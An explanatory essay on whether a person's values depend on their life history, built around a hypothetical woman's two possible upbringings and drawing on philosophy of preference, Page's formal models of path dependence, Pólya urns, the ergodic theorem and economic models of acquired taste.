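# Path dependence in human values: whether a person's values converge or depend on their life history

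## The question and its terms

Human values are path dependent if what a person cares about depends on the life they have led: who raised them, what happened to them and, on some accounts, in what order. Hardly anyone doubts that upbringing has some effect on values. People disagree about whether the effect fades with age or lasts until death, and whether it would persist even in a person who knew every relevant fact and had thought everything through.

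A newborn named Mira could lead either of two lives. In one, she grows up in a farming village where three generations share a house, the harvest fails every few years and everybody keeps the same fasts. At forty she believes that a daughter owes her elderly parents a place in her home, that only a fool borrows against land, and that God notices whether she prays. In the other, a couple in a large city adopts her in her first week. At forty she phones her parents on Sundays and thinks she owes them affection but not a place in her home. She has started two businesses and lost one, and she would do it again. She has no religion and does not miss it.

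Is one of these sets of values really hers? There are several possible grounds for saying so. One life might contain a mistake that the other avoids, such as a false belief or a fear that somebody beat into her. One set of values might suit her inborn temperament better. Or both Miras might come to hold the same values if they had enough knowledge and time to think, and those shared values would then have some claim to be hers whichever life she had led. It is also possible that nothing makes either set more hers, and that there is only what Mira values in the life she got and what she would have valued in the other.

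### Five terms

A preference is a disposition to rank or choose one option over another. Village Mira, for example, prefers a full grain store to a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that a preference is somebody's evaluation of one thing as better or worse than another. A person can have a preference without acting on it. The encyclopedia's entry on desire gives the example of Janet, who is making no effort to get a mango but would get one if it were less trouble. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery.

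A value is something a person cares about for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Village Mira cares that her parents are safe and fed, and the grain store matters to her only because it feeds them. A value in this sense need not be admirable, so a lifelong grudge can count as one.

People can share a preference without sharing the values behind it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the future would come to agree about what is good, uses health as an example. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters in the end and someone who thinks that only satisfied wishes matter will both want good health, although neither regards it as good in itself. People with the same values can also have different preferences. Forethought notes that two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences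 from it. Similarly, if the village lender seizes land and the city has a bankruptcy court, the two Miras may disagree about borrowing only because its risks differ between the two places.

An idealization is a hypothetical improvement of a person, such as full information or longer reflection, used to define or discover what the person should value. An example is village Mira as she would be if she also knew in detail what city life is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a typical one from the philosopher Richard Arneson: the preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Full-information accounts use this kind of idealization. They hold that what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they knew all the relevant facts. Some idealizations add vivid imagination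 and others add freedom from fear, and a Mira with all the facts may not want the same things as a Mira who also has no fear of her father. So "what she would want on reflection" is an incomplete description unless it specifies the kind of reflection.

Extrapolation is working out what a person would value after some idealization. Yudkowsky (2004) illustrates the simplest kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond that he knows is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this will conclude that Fred "really" wants box B, a step so short that nobody notices taking it. Yudkowsky then asks what the same Fred, now a hunter-gatherer on an imaginary island, would want done with a technology he has never heard of. This Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky expects that different possible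 Freds would reach different answers.

Mira's case also differs from Fred's because his goal of getting the diamond stays fixed while his friend corrects his belief about the boxes, but nobody can hold Mira's goals fixed while working out what they would become.

An endpoint is the set of values a person would hold at the end of one particular path of idealization. For example, one of Mira's endpoints is the set of values village Mira would hold if she spent ten years in the city and then ten years reading theology. Doing the reading before the move would be a different path, which might or might not lead to the same endpoint. A well-known candidate for an endpoint is reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's judgements about cases and their general principles fit together after mutual adjustment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it "the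 end-point of a deliberative process". Neither "endpoint" nor "reflective equilibrium" implies that a person has only one.

So history can affect the result at two stages. It shapes who Mira is when she begins to reflect, and it then includes the sequence of books, conversations and experiences she reflects through. A theory could accept an effect at one stage and deny it at the other. It could also hold that the events matter but their order does not, a distinction that has its own formal treatment.

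### Three claims that sound alike

Somebody who says that a person's values depend on their upbringing may mean any of these:

- (a) A person's present values depend on their life history.
- (b) The difference that history makes lasts through life.
- (c) The difference would survive full information and careful reflection.

Even if (a) is true, (b) may be false. Suppose Mira's father loses his shop when she is seventeen. At twenty she cares about security for its own sake, and more than almost anything else. If the shop had survived, she would hardly think about security at that age. But in either case, after twenty-five more years of work, marriage and children, she would care about it to exactly the same degree at forty-five. A researcher who met her only at twenty would find a real effect of her history but would be wrong to call it permanent.

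(b) does not make (c) true either. Suppose village Mira hates the people across the river because her grandmother told her they had poisoned the well. She wishes them ill as an end in itself, and does so until she dies. City Mira has never heard of them, so the difference lasts for life. But a tannery upstream fouled the well, and a file in a provincial archive proves it. The difference lasts because village Mira never reads the file. If she had, she would have been ashamed of the hatred and dropped it.

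Suppose instead that both Miras learn everything that bears on how children should treat ageing parents, understand each other's lives about as well as anyone can without having led them, and think for as long as they like. Village Mira still believes that a daughter owes her parents a home, city Mira still denies it, and neither has made an error that the other could point out. In that case (c) is true of this value, because Mira's history has shaped her endpoint as well as her opinions at forty.

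Claim (c) does not require (b) either, because a difference that would survive perfect reflection may still not last a lifetime. The two Miras differ about security at twenty. If each were given full information then, they might still disagree after all their thinking, even though another twenty-five years of ordinary life would have brought them together. Habit and company can remove a difference that argument would not. Evidence about how people change as they age therefore bears directly on (b) but only indirectly on (c).

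Each of the three claims can be true of some of a person's values and false of others. Mira's attitude to risk could be a passing effect of her teens, while her view of family duty could depend fundamentally on her life history.

Some of the relevant preferences may not exist yet. Village Mira has never had to choose between nursing her mother and sending her own daughter to a school abroad, and she has no ranking of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap like this. There may be exactly one way to fill the gap, so that Mira would discover her ranking by thinking harder. There may be several ways to fill it, and her present preferences don't determine which. Or she may be unable to fill it at all because she cannot compare the two goods, like the encyclopedia's example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would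 be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If most of Mira's gaps can be filled in several ways, she may have several endpoints even before anyone compares her with the Mira of the other life.

### Who converges with whom

Convergence here means that different starting points or histories lead to the same values under some stated condition, such as growing old, moving to the same country, or learning all the facts. It also matters whose values are supposed to converge.

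The question about the two Miras concerns one person's possible selves. Whether different people would end up with the same values is a separate question. Mira might reach the same values in every life she could have lived. Her neighbour Tomas, who has different parents and a different temperament, might also reach the same values in all of his possible lives, but they might not be Mira's. It is also possible that everybody now alive would agree on reflection only because they grew up with much the same schools, films and markets. They would then share values with their contemporaries, even though each of them would have reached different values from a different past.

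Agreement between people today does not settle whether they would agree on reflection. Forethought compares this to two people who leave the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together, whichever directions they took, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in heading puts them far apart. The comparison also applies to two possible selves of one person who agree at forty but have not yet reflected much. The dispute is partly about whether reflection is like this or more like walking downhill into a single valley.

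A third claim concerns the species. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about artificial intelligence, proposes that humans owe much of their kindness to an accident of evolution. On this account, early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as models. The mechanism for imagining someone else's pain was never fully separated from the mechanism for feeling one's own, so people wince when a stranger drops a rock on his toe. Intelligent creatures with a different ancestry might have formed alliances by calculating kinship and never come to care about strangers.

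That could be true even if (c) were false of every human being. Both Miras and Tomas have human brains. If every human brain, once fully informed, arrived at the same values, those values would depend on the history of the species but not on the history of the individual. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar distinction between the species and the individual. It treats cultural influence and individual variation as additions to the biological story, and guesses that better knowledge of the facts would remove some human disagreements but not all of them.

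Some people defend the contrary view of the species, or at least take it seriously. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists as one possibility that most intelligent beings anywhere share similar preferences, because there are facts about which preferences one should have and advanced civilizations tend to discover them. If those facts determined every preference and every reflective mind could find them, Mira's possible selves would converge along with everyone else's. But convergence among Mira's selves would not imply convergence among everyone, because her selves could all reach the same values without anyone else, human or otherwise, having a reason to share them.

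### Who needs an answer

A parent does, because a parent partly decides which life the child gets. Yudkowsky states a rough safeguard for adult friends, which is not to act on a guess about what a friend would want beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He names parents and children as a recognised exception. A newborn cannot agree to anything, and the adult who might later approve of her upbringing is partly a product of it. If (c) is false, she might at least have given the same judgment after any other upbringing, but if (c) is true, another upbringing might have produced an adult who approved just as sincerely of something else.

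A doctor deciding for an unconscious patient faces a narrower problem. The doctor wants to know what this patient would choose given the life she has had, so it hardly matters what she would have valued if she had lived in another city. But suppose she signed a refusal of life support at thirty and became devout at fifty. The doctor then has to judge whether her new values were likely to last, and whether to follow what she last said or what she would say if she understood her present condition.

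Economists who measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Few philosophers hold that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the usual remedy is to exclude some preferences or to replace a person's actual preferences with idealized ones. The encyclopedia adds that there seems to be no easy way to infer the idealized preferences from the actual ones. Where (c) is true, there may also be more than one set of idealized preferences for the same person. A law that obliges adult children to house their parents could then raise one Mira's welfare and lower the other's, even if both were fully informed.

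Anyone designing a system that learns what people want, from their choices or their answers to questions, has to decide what it should learn. It could aim at the preferences people have this week, the values behind them, or the values people would reach on reflection. The most ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The AI would do this only to the extent that most of them would want the same things (Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*). A designer with this aim needs to know whether people would converge with one another, and whether each person has a single endpoint.

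## What makes a process path-dependent

Mira's upbringing might affect her values for a few years, for the rest of her life, or even after unlimited reflection. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) defines terms that distinguish these kinds of claims. Scott Page, who studies complex systems, was writing for political scientists, who he thought used "path dependence" so loosely that it meant little more than that history matters. His examples are institutions and elections, but his definitions apply to anything that happens in steps, including a person's life.

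### Histories, outcomes and the long run

A process in Page's framework produces one outcome at each date. The history at that date is the ordered list of everything relevant so far: past outcomes, and any outside circumstances such as a drought. An outcome function takes the history and yields the next outcome:

xₜ₊₁ = Gₜ(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history up to date t and xₜ₊₁ is the next outcome. The function G has a subscript because it may change over time. It may also give probabilities instead of a definite outcome. If a famine in childhood raises Mira's chance of hoarding grain at forty from 10 to 30 per cent, her hoarding depends on her history, even though she will probably not hoard in either case.

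Page calls a process outcome-dependent if the outcome in a period depends on past outcomes or on the time period. He calls it equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution over outcomes depends on past outcomes. This distribution is the share of time each outcome takes up once the process has run long enough for the shares to settle. In one of Page's examples, eligible men in early Stuart England took turns in elected office. Who held a seat in a given year depended on who had held it before, but in the long run each man held it about equally often.

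Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, because the long run can't differ unless some individual periods differ. Outcome dependence does not imply equilibrium dependence, and Page lists confusing the two among the common mistakes in his field. Scholars show that one event depended on an earlier one and conclude that the whole course of the future changed. A researcher who met Mira only at twenty, soon after her father lost his shop, could make the same mistake about her.

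Page also classifies processes by how much of their history one must know to predict what comes next. If Mira lends money only when the grain store is full, and always does so then, her possible histories fall into two classes according to whether the store is full, and only the class matters. Page calls these classes states, and a process with a fixed, finite number of them is state-dependent. In a phat-dependent process ("phat" is an anagram of "path"), it matters which outcomes occurred and how often, but not in what order. In a path-dependent process, in his strict sense, the order can matter too. He gives the example of jurors who announce their opinions one after another. The process is phat-dependent if each juror considers only the number of earlier votes for guilt and innocence, and path-dependent if it also matters to a juror who spoke first.

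### Two urns

Many social scientists use the Pólya urn as their standard model of path dependence. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour.

Suppose the first three draws are maroon and the fourth is brown. The first maroon has probability 1/2. The urn then holds two maroon balls and one brown, so the second maroon has probability 2/3, and the third has probability 3/4. After three maroon draws, the urn holds four maroon balls and one brown, so brown has probability 1/5. The whole sequence has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. If the brown ball comes first and the three maroon ones follow, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Both sequences leave four maroon balls and two brown in the urn, so the next draw is maroon with probability 2/3 either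 way.

Three maroon balls and one brown ball can be drawn in four orders, which together have a probability of 1/5. The other four possible totals also have a probability of 1/5 each, so drawing four maroon balls in a row is as likely as drawing two of each color.

As the urn fills, each new ball changes the proportions less, and the share of maroon balls settles. It can settle at any value; Page mentions 80 per cent in one run and 63 per cent in another. The long-run share therefore depends on history. Early draws influence it more than late ones because they change the odds of every later draw. Once the totals are known, however, the order of past draws doesn't matter, because the odds of the next draw depend only on the number of balls of each colour.

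If a life worked like this, Mira's first few choices between duty and adventure might lead her to favour one of them for the rest of her life. A biographer who knew how often she had chosen each would not need to know the order. Page doubts that historians think of their subjects this way. He asks whether George Washington's decision to free his slaves would still make sense to someone who read the pages of a Washington biography in random order.

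Now suppose the person at the urn adds a ball of the opposite colour after each draw. Page calls this the balancing process. Three maroon draws and one brown, in any order, leave two maroon balls and four brown, so the chance of another maroon is only 1/3. If a large urn reached 60 per cent maroon, maroon would be drawn more often than brown, so more brown balls than maroon would be added and the maroon share would fall back towards a half. Every draw depends on the earlier ones, but the long-run share is always a half. A person who longs for company after a month alone, and for solitude after a month of company, behaves a little like this urn.

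The balancing urn also shows that phat dependence does not require every order to be equally likely. Drawing three maroon balls and then a brown one has probability 1/30, while drawing the brown ball first and then three maroon ones has probability 1/15. Both orders still leave the same urn, which is all the definition requires.

A tendency that strengthens itself need not produce several possible long-run results, though people often assume it must. In Page's counterexample, an urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, which raises the chance of maroon from 1/3 to 2/5, so maroon reinforces itself. But drawing brown in period t adds 2ᵗ brown balls, so the share of brown approaches 100 per cent in every run. Page suspects that petrol cars beat electric ones a century ago in a similar way. Both became more attractive as more people bought them,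 but petrol gained so much more that it would have won nearly every time. So even if Mira's piety and her taste for risk both deepen with practice, it does not follow that she could have ended up with either.

Page puts more weight on constraints. Money and time spent on one project are unavailable for another, and he adds that people's mental capacity is also limited. During the years Mira spends on the farm, she cannot find out whether she would have loved running a business.

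Other writers use "path-dependent" for what Page calls equilibrium-dependent. The economist Paul David popularized the idea of path dependence with his account of how the QWERTY keyboard came to dominate typewriters. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) applies the term to processes whose long-run outcomes depend on their history, whether or not the order of events matters. The Pólya urn is path-dependent by his definition but only phat-dependent by Page's.

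### Small differences at the start

Path dependence is easy to confuse with sensitivity to initial conditions, the property behind the saying that a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane. Sensitive systems of this kind are deterministic. A fixed rule determines everything that follows from the starting point, and applying it repeatedly magnifies tiny differences between starting points. The Pólya urn, by contrast, is random, and its early draws change the odds of later ones without determining them. Page compares this to the common law, where courts usually follow precedent but sometimes overturn it. David says that equating path dependence with chaos is incorrect.

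Sensitivity to the starting point and path dependence can each occur without the other. If a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced by 4x(1 − x), starting points of 0.3 and 0.3001 soon give sequences with no visible resemblance. Yet almost every starting point leads to the same long-run distribution, meaning the share of time the sequence spends in each part of the range. In the Pólya urn, by contrast, every run starts with the same two balls, but different runs end with different shares of each color.

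For Mira, then, the theory that tiny differences at birth grow into large ones is different from the theory that chance events after birth turn her in one direction or another. The second could be true even of two newborns who were exactly alike.

### When the start cannot matter

Under the ergodic theorem for finite processes, a process has exactly one long-run distribution, whatever state it starts in, if it meets three conditions. It must have a finite number of states, the rules that produce outcomes and lead from one state to the next must stay the same, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other, however improbable the route. Page thinks that historians and social scientists neglect the theorem, and that it sets a high bar for claims that history matters in the long run.

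For the probabilities at each single date to converge as well, the process must also be aperiodic, meaning that the possible numbers of steps from a state back to itself have no common divisor greater than 1. Page's example of two parties that take turns at the top of the ballot does not meet this condition. Each party is on top in half of all elections, whoever went first, but which party is on top in any given election, even the thousandth, still depends on who went first.

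The theorem can fail to apply to a process in four ways, each of which breaks one of its assumptions. Breaking an assumption makes lasting dependence on the starting point possible but does not guarantee it. For a human life, then, we need to ask both whether it breaks an assumption and whether its starting point then makes a lasting difference.

The outcome function may change over time, so that the same state leads to different outcomes at different dates. This surely happens in human lives. An eight-year-old girl who cares above all about her father's approval will do as he says, while a thirty-year-old woman who cares about it just as much may hide things from him. But this is a change in how a person acts on a value, and it gives no reason to think that two girls who began with different values will continue to differ.

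The rule that leads from one state to the next may also change, and this matters more for values. A week with a new friend may change a ten-year-old more than a fifty-year-old. Common statistical models use a single number for the share of the previous period's level that carries over into the present. Jackson and Kollman (2010), in *A Formulation of Path Dependence with an Empirical Example*, conclude that path dependence requires this share to change over time and to reach 1 at some point. Otherwise the long-run result depends only on current conditions.

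Suppose that two versions of Mira differ by 0.4 on some scale at the age of ten, and that nine-tenths of the difference carries over each year. The gap shrinks to 0.14 by the time they are twenty and to about 0.002 by the time they are sixty. If instead the whole difference carries over each year from the age of twenty, the gap stays at 0.14 until they die. Whether values harden this much with age is an empirical question. The rule for how a person's values change can also change because other people change. Page gives the example of a voter whose chance of switching ideology depends on the ideologies of other voters, which can sustain more than one long-run result. Village Mira, whose neighbours all keep the same fasts, is in a similar position.

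The theorem also requires a finite number of states. The Pólya urn doesn't meet this condition, because balls are added to it indefinitely. A person who remembered everything wouldn't meet it either, since her history would grow longer every day, but nobody remembers everything. Even if a human brain has only finitely many distinguishable states, there are far too many for anyone to pass through more than a tiny fraction of them, and Page notes that with enough states the long-run distribution becomes a meaningless prediction.

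The list of possible states can also change over time. Brenner and zu Jeddeloh (2023), in *Path dependence in an evolving system*, give the example of word processors. Unforeseen new ones keep appearing and no one goes back to Word 2.0, so the shares of users cannot settle into a stable distribution. The aims available to people change too. A girl born in 1900 could not have hoped to become a programmer, and no one today can hope to be a lady-in-waiting at the court of the Tsar. Values tied to such aims may have no long-run distribution, whether shared or not. More general values, such as wanting respect, are more likely to have one.

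The last way a process can be path-dependent is for some states to be unreachable from others. A single state of no return is not enough, because the process then ends in the same place whatever happens first. David calls such a process "pre-destined". If the rules for moving between states stay fixed, the outcome is path-dependent in his sense once there are two or more separate regions that the process cannot leave after entering. Death is a state of no return in every life, so a claim about Mira's long-run values has to be about where they would go if she went on living.

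It is unclear whether people enter such regions while they are alive. Many events are irreversible, such as the birth of a child or the loss of a parent, but their effects on values may not be. A mother can come to care about her work as much as she did before her child was born. Page warns that it is harder than it sounds to show that a state is out of reach. One has to rule out every route to it, and people do leave religious orders, forgive murderers and lose the ambitions that dominated their youth.

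Yet a route may exist but be too improbable to matter within one lifetime. Suppose a devout person has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing her faith, and an unbeliever has the same chance of finding it. By the theorem, everyone would spend half of an endless life devout, whichever way they began. Over sixty years, however, about 94 per cent of people would never change. For this value, claim (b), that the difference history makes lasts through life, would be true of nearly everyone, even though the process has only one long-run distribution.

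### A life made of two experiences

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from a study of people. Let w be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to independence over loyalty when the two conflict. The model includes only two kinds of experience. Experience L, such as being rescued by one's family, halves w. Experience H, such as a success won alone, moves w halfway to 1.

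Start at 0.5. L followed by H takes the weight to 0.25 and then to 0.625. H followed by L takes it to 0.75 and then to 0.375. The same two experiences have left one person leaning towards independence and the other towards loyalty, so this process is path-dependent in Page's strict sense. (Order can also affect moral judgements and choices among successive offers, for reasons of their own.)

The starting point, however, soon stops mattering. If two people have the same experiences in the same order, each experience halves the gap between them, so after ten experiences even people who began at 0 and 1 are less than 0.001 apart. The order of recent experiences still matters as much as ever, because each experience counts half as much as the one after it. The latest decides which side of 0.5 a person is on, the one before it decides which half of that side, and so on. *Modeling, Measuring, and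 Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* (Jackson and Kollman, 2012) describes processes of this general type, in which recent history matters and early conditions do not.

Now let the experiences continue for ever, with a coin toss deciding between L and H each time. Whatever the start, the probabilities approach the same distribution, in which the weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. (The weight can take infinitely many values, so the finite theorem does not cover this case. The repeated halving of gaps does the work instead, which also confirms that an infinite number of states need not make the past permanent.)

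But nobody's weight ever settles. The next experience moves it by 0.25 on average, in the thousandth year as much as in the first, and two people with independent experiences will differ by a third of the whole scale on average, however long they live. The weights have a unique long-run distribution that doesn't depend on where people began, but this doesn't mean that two people end up agreeing or that either of them approaches a definite weight. To show that Mira's values have a single endpoint, one would need to show both that they stop changing and that her starting point stops affecting them.

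Surroundings also matter in this model, but only while they last. In a village where 20 per cent of experiences are of type H, the average weight is 0.2, and in a city where 70 per cent are, it is 0.7. If a woman moves from the village to the city, the village will have almost no effect on her weight after ten experiences in the city. Two populations could therefore differ for centuries without childhood having a permanent effect on anyone.

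However, people choose many of their experiences, and this can make the starting point matter in the long run again. Suppose the chance of H equals the weight, so that people who value independence more have more experiences that strengthen it. Each experience then moves the weight up or down but leaves it unchanged on average, and over time the weight approaches either 0 or 1. Someone who starts at 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of ending up near 1 and a 30 per cent chance of ending up near 0. L and H have the same effects as before, but a person's values now influence which of them she experiences, and this change alone makes the dependence on the starting point permanent instead of temporary.

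The second example involves no chance. At each step, a weight above 0.5 moves halfway to 1, and a weight below 0.5 halves. A person might follow this rule if she noticed only the evidence for the side she already leaned towards. Starting weights of 0.51 and 0.49 move to 0.755 and 0.245 at the first step, and after ten steps they are within 0.001 of 1 and 0 and stay there. No sequence of steps can cross 0.5, so this process falls outside the theorem by the fourth route. A small difference between two starting weights changes the outcome only when they are on opposite sides of 0.5, since 0.6 and 0.9 both lead to 1. If reflection worked like this, each person would have a definite endpoint, but people who began almost in agreement could still reach opposite ones.

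### The order in which people meet institutions

Bednar and Page (2018), in *When Order Affects Performance*, developed a richer model in which order has lasting effects. They represent an institution as a game in which people either follow tradition or innovate. In one game, two players get 9 each if they both follow tradition, 7 each if they both innovate, and 4 each if they choose differently. In another, the 9 and 7 are swapped.

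In a society's first game, everyone makes the choice with the highest payoff. In the second, three-quarters of the people start by repeating their choice from the first, and the other quarter start with the choice that would have the highest payoff if everyone made it. Everyone then switches to whichever choice actually has the higher payoff. If the game favouring tradition comes first, then in the second game tradition has an average payoff of ¾ × 7 + ¼ × 4 = 6.25, and innovation has ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 9 = 5.25. The innovators switch to tradition, and the society stays traditional even though everyone would have had a higher payoff if they had all innovated. If the games come in the opposite order, the society innovates in both.

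Incentives can be strong enough to override this. With the same three-quarters carrying over their habits, any game in which one choice pays more than 10 and the other less than 6 has the same result whatever came before. If nearly everyone carries over old behaviour, the first game almost entirely determines what people do in later ones, and the order of those later games makes little difference. In Bednar and Page's simulations, a society's eventual leaning was about twice as likely to match its first game as to differ from it when the carry-over was weak, and about seven times as likely when it was strong.

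In this model, history changes people's behaviour but not what they care about for its own sake, which is always a higher payoff. The model therefore doesn't show how a village and a city form different characters. The traditional society keeps its old ways because anyone who innovates alone will mostly meet traditionalists and get a payoff of 4. Its members have acquired a habit and a good reason to stick to it, but they would switch at once if they could all switch together.

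There is some experimental evidence that precedents hold groups back in this way. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* reports an experiment with the stag hunt, a game in which players do best if they all take a risk together but each can play safe alone. When groups were randomly assigned a history, a record of playing the worse outcome made the better one harder to reach. Comparisons between groups that had built up their own histories exaggerated this effect, partly because people differ in their attitudes to risk, and some groups had a poor record because their members were cautious to begin with.

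## How experience changes a preference, and when it only seems to

Village Mira sings devotional songs most evenings, while city Mira has hardly heard one and would rather play cards. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argue that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. On their view, both Miras have always wanted the same things, but village Mira has learned to get more out of an hour of singing. They reject the more obvious kind of explanation, that different upbringings gave the Miras different tastes.

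If that is right, a good deal of what looks like path dependence in values is really path dependence in skill.

### Identical tastes, different pasts

People in Stigler and Becker's model don't want market goods for their own sake. They use goods, time and skill to produce the things they do want, such as the appreciation of music. Their utility is

U = U(M, Z)

where M is the amount of music appreciation and Z is everything else they enjoy. M depends on the hours a person spends on music and on her "music capital", the training and experience that help her appreciate it. Past listening adds to this capital, so the same hour yields more appreciation to an experienced listener. She listens more because appreciation has become cheaper for her to produce, while the function U stays the same.

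Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, added a rule for how the capital wears away. In its simplest form it is

dS/dt = c(t) − δS(t)

where S is the stock left by past consumption, c is the current rate of consumption, and δ is the rate at which the stock decays.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Both Miras have five free hours a week. An hour of cards gives either of them 5 units of enjoyment, and an hour of singing gives 2 + S/10, where S is her stock of singing experience. Each hour of singing adds 1 to the stock, and a tenth of the stock fades each week. Village Mira has sung five hours a week since childhood, so her stock has settled at 50, where she gains 5 and loses 5 each week. An hour of singing therefore gives her 7 units, while City Mira, who has no stock, would get 2. If each of them does whatever she would enjoy more that week, Village Mira will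 sing and City Mira will play cards for the rest of their lives.

Mira enjoys singing and cards equally when her stock is 30. If village Mira lost her voice for five weeks, her stock would fall to 29.5 and she would switch to cards permanently. If a friend got city Mira to sing for nine weeks, her stock would reach 30.6 and she would keep singing without the friend. Becker and Murphy reach a similar result in a fuller model, in which a period of stress or peer pressure can start an addiction that outlasts it. Their example is soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam, but most of these soldiers stopped after they came home, so the permanent effect that the model allows was not the usual outcome.

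The example assumes that the Miras are short-sighted, whereas Stigler and Becker assume that people plan ahead. City Mira would enjoy singing less than cards for the first nine weeks and more after that, and by the 23rd week her total enjoyment would be higher than with cards. If she knew this and cared about next autumn as much as about today, she would start singing, and the two Miras would end up alike. But knowledge and patience don't always make people alike. In Becker and Murphy's model, even people who fully anticipate the future can have more than one stable level of consumption, and their past determines which one they reach.

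Stigler and Becker explain custom in the same way. When a village modernises, the young change their behaviour more than the old. An old farmer has a lifetime of skills suited to the old ways and few years left to profit from new ones, so he would change less than his grandson even if they wanted exactly the same things. The difference in behaviour need not mean that old people are more attached to tradition, which is the usual explanation.

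Some habits only save effort. A buyer who keeps returning to the same grain merchant might seem loyal, even if she feels nothing for him and is only avoiding the cost of another search. Suppose a search for the cheapest merchant costs C, he charges p, and his price rises at a rate g per purchase relative to what a new search would find. Stigler and Becker show that the best number of purchases between searches is about √(2C/gp). If a search costs half as much as a purchase and g is 1 per cent, she should make about ten purchases from the same merchant before searching again.

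### Telling skill from value

Choices made at a single moment cannot show which explanation is right. With village Mira's stock fixed at 50, 2 + S/10 equals 7, and the same number could equally well describe a woman who had come to love singing for itself. Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and defend it as a useful rule for research. They also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

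Observations over time are more informative. If village Mira has only a stock of skill, her interest in singing should fade when the skill does. But suppose she goes deaf at fifty and still gives money anonymously every year so that the temple can keep its choir. She can no longer enjoy the music, and nobody thinks better of her for the gift. We would naturally conclude that she values the singing itself.

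Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, suggest another test, which is whether a person would press a magic button that delivers the outcome of an activity without the activity. Someone who drinks coffee only for the caffeine would press it, while someone who likes the taste would not, and would happily drink good decaffeinated coffee alone. If village Mira would press a button that kept her parents safe, fed and content in somebody else's house, she values their welfare. If she would not, housing them herself is part of what she values. Testing whether her values had changed would require asking her at two different ages.

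Becker and Murphy argue that their theory differs from theories of changing preferences in more than wording. In many of the rival theories, a person has several personalities that fight for control, and the sober one joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the one that drinks. In Becker and Murphy's theory, the addict follows a single consistent plan, so she will smoke less today if she expects cigarettes to cost more next year. As evidence that smokers look ahead, they point out that cigarette consumption per person in the United States was 34 per cent lower eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. This suggests that many smokers cared about their future health, but it doesn't show that years of smoking had left their tastes unchanged, since a person with a newly acquired taste can also respond to a health warning.

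The article *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* distinguishes three reasons a person's preferences may change: she has new information, her prior beliefs have changed as well, or her fundamental desires have changed. Only the last is a change of values in the sense used here.

Even if the stock never decays, or nobody lives long enough for it to run down, whether Mira has a skill or a value still matters for claim (c), that the difference history makes would survive full information and reflection. It doesn't matter to a friend choosing her a present, or for claim (b), that the difference lasts through life, which is true either way. If the Miras have the same utility function, they agree about how good each combination of activity and stock is. Both rank singing with a stock of 50 above cards, and cards above singing with no stock. City Mira could then wish that she had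 grown up with the songs without changing her mind about anything. If their values differ, they could know everything about both lives and still disagree about which was better.

The stock model is less convincing for family duty than for music. It applies only if both Miras want some further thing, such as esteem or a clear conscience, that village Mira produces by housing her parents. But she wants her parents to be housed, and a pill that cleared her conscience would not satisfy her if they were sleeping in the street.

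### Finding out what one likes

A person may also seem to acquire a preference when she has only learned what something is like. For example, someone who expects to hate sushi may try it and find it delicious. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have stable tastes but may learn what they are only through experience.

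Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, studied how complete such learning would be. They had 646 people play an online game in which each player spent a budget over 10 or 20 rounds. Players could always buy "bread", which was worth 65 points a unit. The game also had nine imaginary fruits, each with a fixed value between 50 and 80. Players saw only a rough guess of a fruit's value until they bought one, which revealed the true value.

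Suppose a player guesses that a fruit is worth 55 when it is worth 75. If she goes by her guess, she buys bread instead and never finds out. If she guesses 75 and the fruit is worth 55, she tries it and discovers her mistake. People therefore correct their overestimates more often than their underestimates, and Delaney and colleagues found that players' beliefs did become too pessimistic. Players learned most of the values, but those with smaller budgets or fewer rounds learned less. Their choices became steadier as the game went on, even though some players were still missing fruits they would have been better off buying, so steady choices are poor evidence that people know what they like.

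The experimenters assigned the values, so the game shows how people explore when they have hidden preferences, but not whether people have such preferences outside the laboratory.

If they do, the two Miras may share a talent and a liking for business that only city Mira had the chance to notice. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025) concludes that people are less likely to learn their preferences for things that are rare, expensive or available only in large quantities. This applies to careers, marriages and religious vocations, which nobody can try in small amounts. Other people also influence what a person tries. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) points out that firms, digital platforms and policymakers often design the sequence and mix of experiences from which consumers learn their tastes.

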